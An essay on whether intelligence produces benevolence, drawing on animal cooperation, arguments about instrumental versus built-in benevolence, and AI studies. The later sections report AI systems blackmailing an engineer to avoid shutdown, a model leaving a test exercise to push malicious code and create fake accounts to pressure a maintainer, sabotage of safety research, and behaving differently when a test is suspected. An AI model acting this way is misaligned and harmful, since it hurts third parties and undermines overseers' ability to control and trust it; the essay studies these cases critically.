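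The contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos is smaller than people used to think. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 189 apes in 22 zoo groups, which showed no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while bonobos of both sexes were about equally aggressive. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species.

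Animals can also tolerate others without helping them. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave Burkart's task to a group of 13 bonobos. In five sessions of 70 trials each, the adults never gave food to another bonobo, and three youngsters did so eight times in total. This was only one group, and bonobos have helped each other in some other experiments. But the result fits the idea that apes whose mothers raise their young mostly alone have less of an urge to give food to others.

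### Liars and true friends

In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with each other, an idea now called the social intelligence hypothesis. A rival, unlike fruit, changes its plans when you change yours. Robin Dunbar later supported the hypothesis by showing that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of their brain. But a 2017 analysis of more than 140 primate species found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

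Octopuses are another difficulty for the idea that intelligence and cooperation evolve together. They use tools and solve problems, but mostly live alone and die young. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* is both the title and the conclusion of a recent paper on octopuses and their relatives. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses evolved their intelligence separately, and evidently without living in groups.

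Animals can also cooperate without being clever. An ant has perhaps a quarter of a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human, but ants build nests, raise young and defend the colony together. Most workers have no offspring. They help the queen, usually their mother, produce more sisters, who share many of their genes. Evolution can therefore favour workers that die for the colony, whether or not they care about anyone. Many ants will also fight a neighbouring colony to the death.

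Even if social life made primates intelligent, it didn't necessarily make them kind. A monkey that finds a tree full of figs will eat best if the others share their food with it but don't find out about the tree. Intelligence helps the monkey hide its discovery and helps the others detect the deception. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp reported in 2004 that primates with a larger neocortex deceive each other more often.

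Social life can nevertheless produce sincere affection, as Yudkowsky explains in *Creating Friendly AI*. A hunter would rather ally himself with someone who will feed him if he breaks his leg than with someone who will leave once he stops being useful. He can often tell them apart, because humans aren't very good at lying. Loyal people therefore attract more allies, and over many generations evolution favours people who really are loyal.

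This depends on the hunter's friends needing allies and being bad at pretending. A superintelligence might need no allies and be good at pretending.

### Would honesty pay?

*The Age of Virtuous Machines* is more hopeful. In it, Hall argues that humans have become morally better over the past forty thousand years mostly because our ideas have improved, and expects intelligent machines to go further. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, programs that cooperated with others and punished cheating did well. Hall thinks machines could cooperate in this way better than people, because they could remember far more partners and offer guarantees of their future behaviour that others could check.

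A machine might also live for a very long time. A human thief can hope to die before anyone finds out, but Hall points out that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed".

He also argues that trade benefits both sides even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You then trade 12 widgets for all eight doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making all of these yourself would have taken eight and a half hours, so you save half an hour. Joe's 12 widgets would have taken him 12 hours, so he saves four.

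This works because you give up two widgets for every doohickey you make, while Joe gives up only one. You both gain if you give him one and a half widgets for each doohickey. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Hall concludes that trading with us will remain worthwhile for AIs however productive they become.

This example supports Hall's point about honesty. Suppose you take Joe's doohickeys one day and refuse to pay. You keep 12 extra widgets, but Joe never trades with you again. If you still want eight doohickeys a day, you have to spend two hours making them, which leaves time for 48 widgets instead of the 52 you had when you traded. You lose four widgets a day, so your gain is gone after three days and you are worse off from then on. Cheating Joe is therefore more foolish the longer you expect to live.

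### When Joe can't refuse

Comparative advantage shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it's better than robbing him of everything. Suppose you are a computer program that could take over Joe's workshop and run a copy of yourself there to make another 64 widgets a day.

| What you do | Your widgets per day | Your doohickeys per day | What Joe has |
|---|---|---|---|
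| Ignore Joe | 48 | 8 | Whatever he makes |
| Trade with Joe | 52 | 8 | 12 widgets |
| Take his workshop | 112 | 8 | Nothing |

Taking Joe's workshop gains you 60 more widgets a day than trading with him. If Joe and the police can make you lose more than that by taking it, you're better off trading. If they can't stop or punish you at all, you have no selfish reason to leave him his workshop. Your having a long life ahead no longer helps Joe, because you would gain the extra 60 widgets every day of it.

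Joe could lose out even if nobody robbed him. Trading with him saves you only half an hour a day, so if arranging the deal and checking his work takes you longer than that, you will stop trading with him. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that he will earn enough to eat.

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that any intelligent agent has reason to get along with its approximate equals, even if its ultimate goal is to exterminate humanity or build a 200-foot cheesecake. But that reason lasts only as long as the others have something it wants or can hurt it. He quotes Michael Butler's remark that, according to Axelrod's book, cooperation needs "rough parity between players" to last. Yudkowsky therefore thought a superintelligence would stay friendly to us only if its friendship had never depended on our being useful.

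Some people hope that if we treat AIs well while they are weak, they will return the favour when they are strong. Yudkowsky replied that a machine would have to value such loyalty for its own sake, and that building one that did would be no easier than building one that was friendly unconditionally. It would also be riskier, because a grateful machine might give us 1% of the galaxy as a reward and keep the rest.

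Hall partly accepts the problem. The chapter lists as "bad news" that AIs may differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Hall also expects companies to build selfish machines and armies to build ones with equally disturbing motives. Hall hopes that many machines of similar power will keep each other honest, but that could protect them from each other without protecting us, just as cooperation among lions doesn't protect zebras.

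### Fox's horses and Cannon's reply

Fox distinguishes instrumental benevolence, which depends on other people's power to reward and punish, from axiomatic benevolence, which doesn't. You are instrumentally benevolent towards Joe while he can refuse to trade, whereas a loyal friend who feeds an injured hunter is axiomatically benevolent. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, humans sometimes start being kind for the rewards and come to value kindness for itself, but a very powerful AI is unlikely to do so, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its original ones.

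Cannon agrees that engineers should build benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to appear, but doubts that a mind without it could last. Fox had used our treatment of horses as an example of what happens to creatures that can't reward or punish us. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is growing, although animals have no more power over us than before. This is a good reply to the claim that the strong never care about the weak, but it is evidence of axiomatic benevolence in humans, who already feel sympathy and can extend it to horses. It doesn't explain how a machine would come to feel sympathy.

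Cannon also asks whether a machine would be superintelligent if it destroyed what it needed to achieve its goal. For instance, a machine whose goal is to win at chess might wipe out everyone it could play against. Such a machine has a reason to keep some opponents, but it could build them itself, and one that makes paperclips might not need people at all.

Finally, Cannon points out that minds can have several competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the situation. He also doubts that a superintelligence could survive without responding to the pressures that made humans more benevolent. But flexibility alone wouldn't make a machine kind, because the machine can only balance goals it already has. Those pressures also acted on creatures who needed each other to find food and raise children, and they might not act on a mind that didn't need anyone.

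### Minds without ancestors

The kindest animals are often those that raise their young together, as marmosets do, or depend on particular partners. An artificial mind has no young and need not have partners, so we can't expect it to become kind for the same reasons, however intelligent it is. But it also lacks the history that led chimpanzees to kill their neighbours, so the animal evidence is no reason to expect cruelty either.

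In Hall's view, children evolved to start out selfish and learn to be good because there was no way to predict how harsh their surroundings would be. Hall suggests that designers could do the reverse and build machines that start out nice and learn selfishness only if they have to. The animal studies don't show that this is impossible, since designers can try to produce kindness without waiting for natural selection to reward it.

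Hall expects something like evolution to apply to AIs, because people will make more copies of the ones they find useful. This might favour machines that care about their users, but it might also favour machines that help for their own benefit, like the four parrots that had worked out that stepping on the perch made their own food come sooner.

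## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Larger language models agree with people about moral dilemmas more closely than smaller ones do, but some very capable models have acted badly when researchers tested their behavior. We need to know how models get their values before we can use these results to judge whether intelligence makes a mind good, because every leading developer tries to shape its models' values.

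### How values get into a language model

A language model first learns to predict human text, in a stage called pretraining. After this stage, it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it to behave the way they want. They show it examples of good answers, and reward it for giving answers that people or other models prefer and for completing tasks, such as fixing software.

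*Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper on how fiction affects AI assistants, describes Marks and colleagues' "persona selection model", a theory of how pretraining and post-training work together. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including ordinary people, fictional ones and other AIs. Post-training then selects one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it.

Either stage of training could make more capable models behave better, even if intelligence itself had no effect. A larger model learns more about nearly everything from its training text, including what people consider decent. Companies that can afford to build large models can also afford careful post-training.

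### Agreement with human judgements

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. This online experiment had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as how old the people were, how many there were and whether they were crossing the road legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor swayed a model's choices, then how far these nine numbers were from the human averages.

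This distance, D, shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to the human averages, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto had already found better agreement in larger models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), but they compared fewer models.

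Myers and Everett attribute this kind of agreement mostly to safety training. Takemoto's data are a small reason to doubt that, because newer models agreed with people no more than older models of the same size did, though safety training has presumably improved. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. Takemoto also preferred models that had been through post-training, because models without it often give unreliable answers. So we can't tell how much of the agreement would remain without post-training.

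A model can agree with the average person without being good. Moral Machine participants tended to favour people of higher social status, so a model that valued an executive and a homeless man equally would count as further from human judgement. Choosing well also required no sacrifice from the models. A con artist could match the human averages perfectly, so these results are mainly evidence of moral competence.

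In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests rose with a model's general ability and with the computing power used to train it. They warned that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety.

### Models that think longer and share less

Games come closer to measuring motivation, because a generous player has to give something up. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to put their points into a shared fund. The game doubles the fund and splits it equally among all four. If each player starts with 100 points and everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. A player who keeps her points while the others contribute gets 250, her own 100 plus a quarter of the 600 in the doubled fund. But if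 all four keep their points, each ends up with only 100.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it reason through 15 steps first, it contributed in only 33. They also compared four ordinary models with versions or closely related models designed to reason before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in this game and in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

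| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (DeepSeek) | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% |

The reasoning version always cooperated less, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude hardly changed, while even DeepSeek's non-reasoning model rarely cooperated. How each company trained its models evidently mattered at least as much as whether they reasoned.

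The reasoning models also gave away less in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to share and the other can't respond. For example, Google's ordinary model gave away 47% of its points on average, and its reasoning model gave 30%. Neither could gain points by giving, so this difference can't come from one model predicting its partner better.

In a ten-round version of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, until GPT-4o began to contribute less. In repeated games between humans, however, Proto and colleagues found that people with higher intelligence scores cooperated more. But the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, which made planning harder.

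Points are worth nothing to a language model, so o1 may have treated the game as an economics exercise. The textbook answer to a single round is to keep your points, and a student can give that answer in an exam and still be generous in her own life. All these models are also far behind today's best. Still, the models that reasoned matched human moral judgements more closely in Takemoto's study and were less generous in this one. We would expect this pattern if reasoning improved moral competence without adding moral motivation.

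### One narrow lesson, a different character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on one task, writing computer code with security flaws. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the model began to say AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from 0% to about 20%, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The effect didn't occur when the people in the training examples asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class.

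The extra training taught the model little new about the world but made it behave much worse, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The model still answered most questions normally, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

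One explanation is the persona selection model. In human writing, a programmer who secretly puts flaws into your software is usually untrustworthy in other ways too, so training a model to act like him on one task may bring out the rest of his character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies that found signs of such character traits inside models and linked them to emergent misalignment. This should encourage optimists a little, because if vices tend to occur together, virtues may too. However, these associations come from human writing, so a mind that learned in some other way might not have them.

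The effect can also arise under more realistic conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat at their tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After ordinary safety training, a model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used training documents to break the model's association between this cheating and being bad.

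In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models that change so easily have values at all. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were coherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, for example, doesn't have coherent preferences. Larger models were more coherent, and the researchers concluded that the models' values go beyond "simply parroting training biases". But coherent values can still be bad, as a miser's are. If models' values become firmer as the models get larger, it matters more which values their training has given them.

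### What models learn from stories about AI

If models learn their character partly from their training text, writing about murderous machines might help to produce them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion words and parts of words, changing only the text about AI. The training text for two of the models included millions of extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. These included science fiction and film plots, as well as news articles, research papers and textbook chapters.

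The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two actions to choose from, one good and one bad. The bad action always offered the AI something tempting, such as power or a way to avoid being shut down. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like about two-thirds of these, and the rest tested whether the models would apply what they had learned to other kinds of situations.

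| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AI had little effect. A model guessing at random would choose badly 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a consistent preference for bad choices, and the documents made no difference to the other questions. Removing ordinary writing about AI made the models choose better, which is better evidence that such writing does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories in particular were responsible. The documents about good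 AI had a much larger effect, which spread to situations they didn't cover.

Some of the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI remained after post-training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on that text chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to train away.

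These models were too weak to carry out long tasks, so the researchers could only test them on choices between two written options. Their post-training was also much simpler than leading companies'. The models trained on documents about good AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability, and the documents didn't protect them against emergent misalignment.

Anthropic has tried something similar with much more capable models. Its earlier research found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that Claude took the scenario for the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as an AI in fiction might. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

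Researchers trained a model on invented stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. We can't tell how much of that drop came from the stories. In a smaller experiment, though, stories alone also reduced misconduct, even though none was specifically about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

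Human characters may influence models too. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained models on stories about people and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the AI assistant.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct more when the examples included ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations closely resembling those in the test, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing a moral dilemma, worked equally well. This resembles the finding that students bought less meat after a lesson on the ethics of eating it. But the students could have rejected the argument, whereas the developers adjusted the model until it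 produced answers like those in the examples.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

Anthropic was already using some of these methods when another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, behaved very badly in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the model's hacking skills on a simulated network. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were switched off.

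Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated, so it might have been making an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued its task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

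Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This looks like the gap between moral competence and moral motivation, but a milder explanation is that the question may lead a model to consider harm that it ignores during a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

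Mythos 5 also seems to have used its intelligence to make excuses. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All the bad arguments they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. They suspect training made the model too keen to finish its tasks, but admit their evidence for this is indirect.

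They then put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% |
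| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable, as did Anthropic's models up to Mythos 5. This may be partly because weaker models couldn't find a way to attack. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave up, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while Anthropic's newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside their task.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A hypothetical model that attacks 60% of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test, would attack in about 59% of runs if it suspected a test in 2% of them. If it suspected a test in 95% of runs, it would attack in only 3%, although its character hadn't changed. Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim this happened,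 but they couldn't rule it out. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Other tests also give mixed results. In April 2026, AISI found that neither of two new Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, started to sabotage safety research on its own, but Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way. Misconduct has also occurred outside simulations, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic describes another case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to make him accept its code after he had rejected it.

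### How far can we extrapolate?

Today's models are good evidence that a mind can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. Internalists, who think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, could deny that these models sincerely judge anything wrong. But a superintelligence might not sincerely judge anything wrong either.

If intelligence gradually improved a mind's goals, we might expect to see some sign of it by now, but the attack rates show no steady improvement as models become more capable. An optimist could still say that present models aren't intelligent enough, and that a much greater mind would see reasons to be good that they miss. No experiment on a weaker model can rule this out, but the optimist needs to explain why the change would happen only at some much higher level.

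The best experiment would be to train a series of increasingly capable models without any moral instruction, give them all the same narrow goal, and see whether the more capable ones behaved more kindly. This would be very hard. Tice and colleagues had to filter out about 9% of their pretraining text just to remove most discussion of AI. Removing everything people have written about right and wrong would mean removing most of history and literature, and a model trained without them might be less capable as a result.

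A superintelligence may also learn differently from today's models. If developers came to rely mostly on rewards for completing tasks instead of human writing, as they did with AlphaZero, it might pick up much less human character, kind or cruel. We could then infer little about it from how today's models absorb that character.

The experiments with stories and reasons show that developers can greatly change how a model behaves. But people could retrain or switch off every model in those experiments. A superintelligence might be the first model they couldn't retrain or switch off, and the good behaviour of weaker models can't show us how it would behave.
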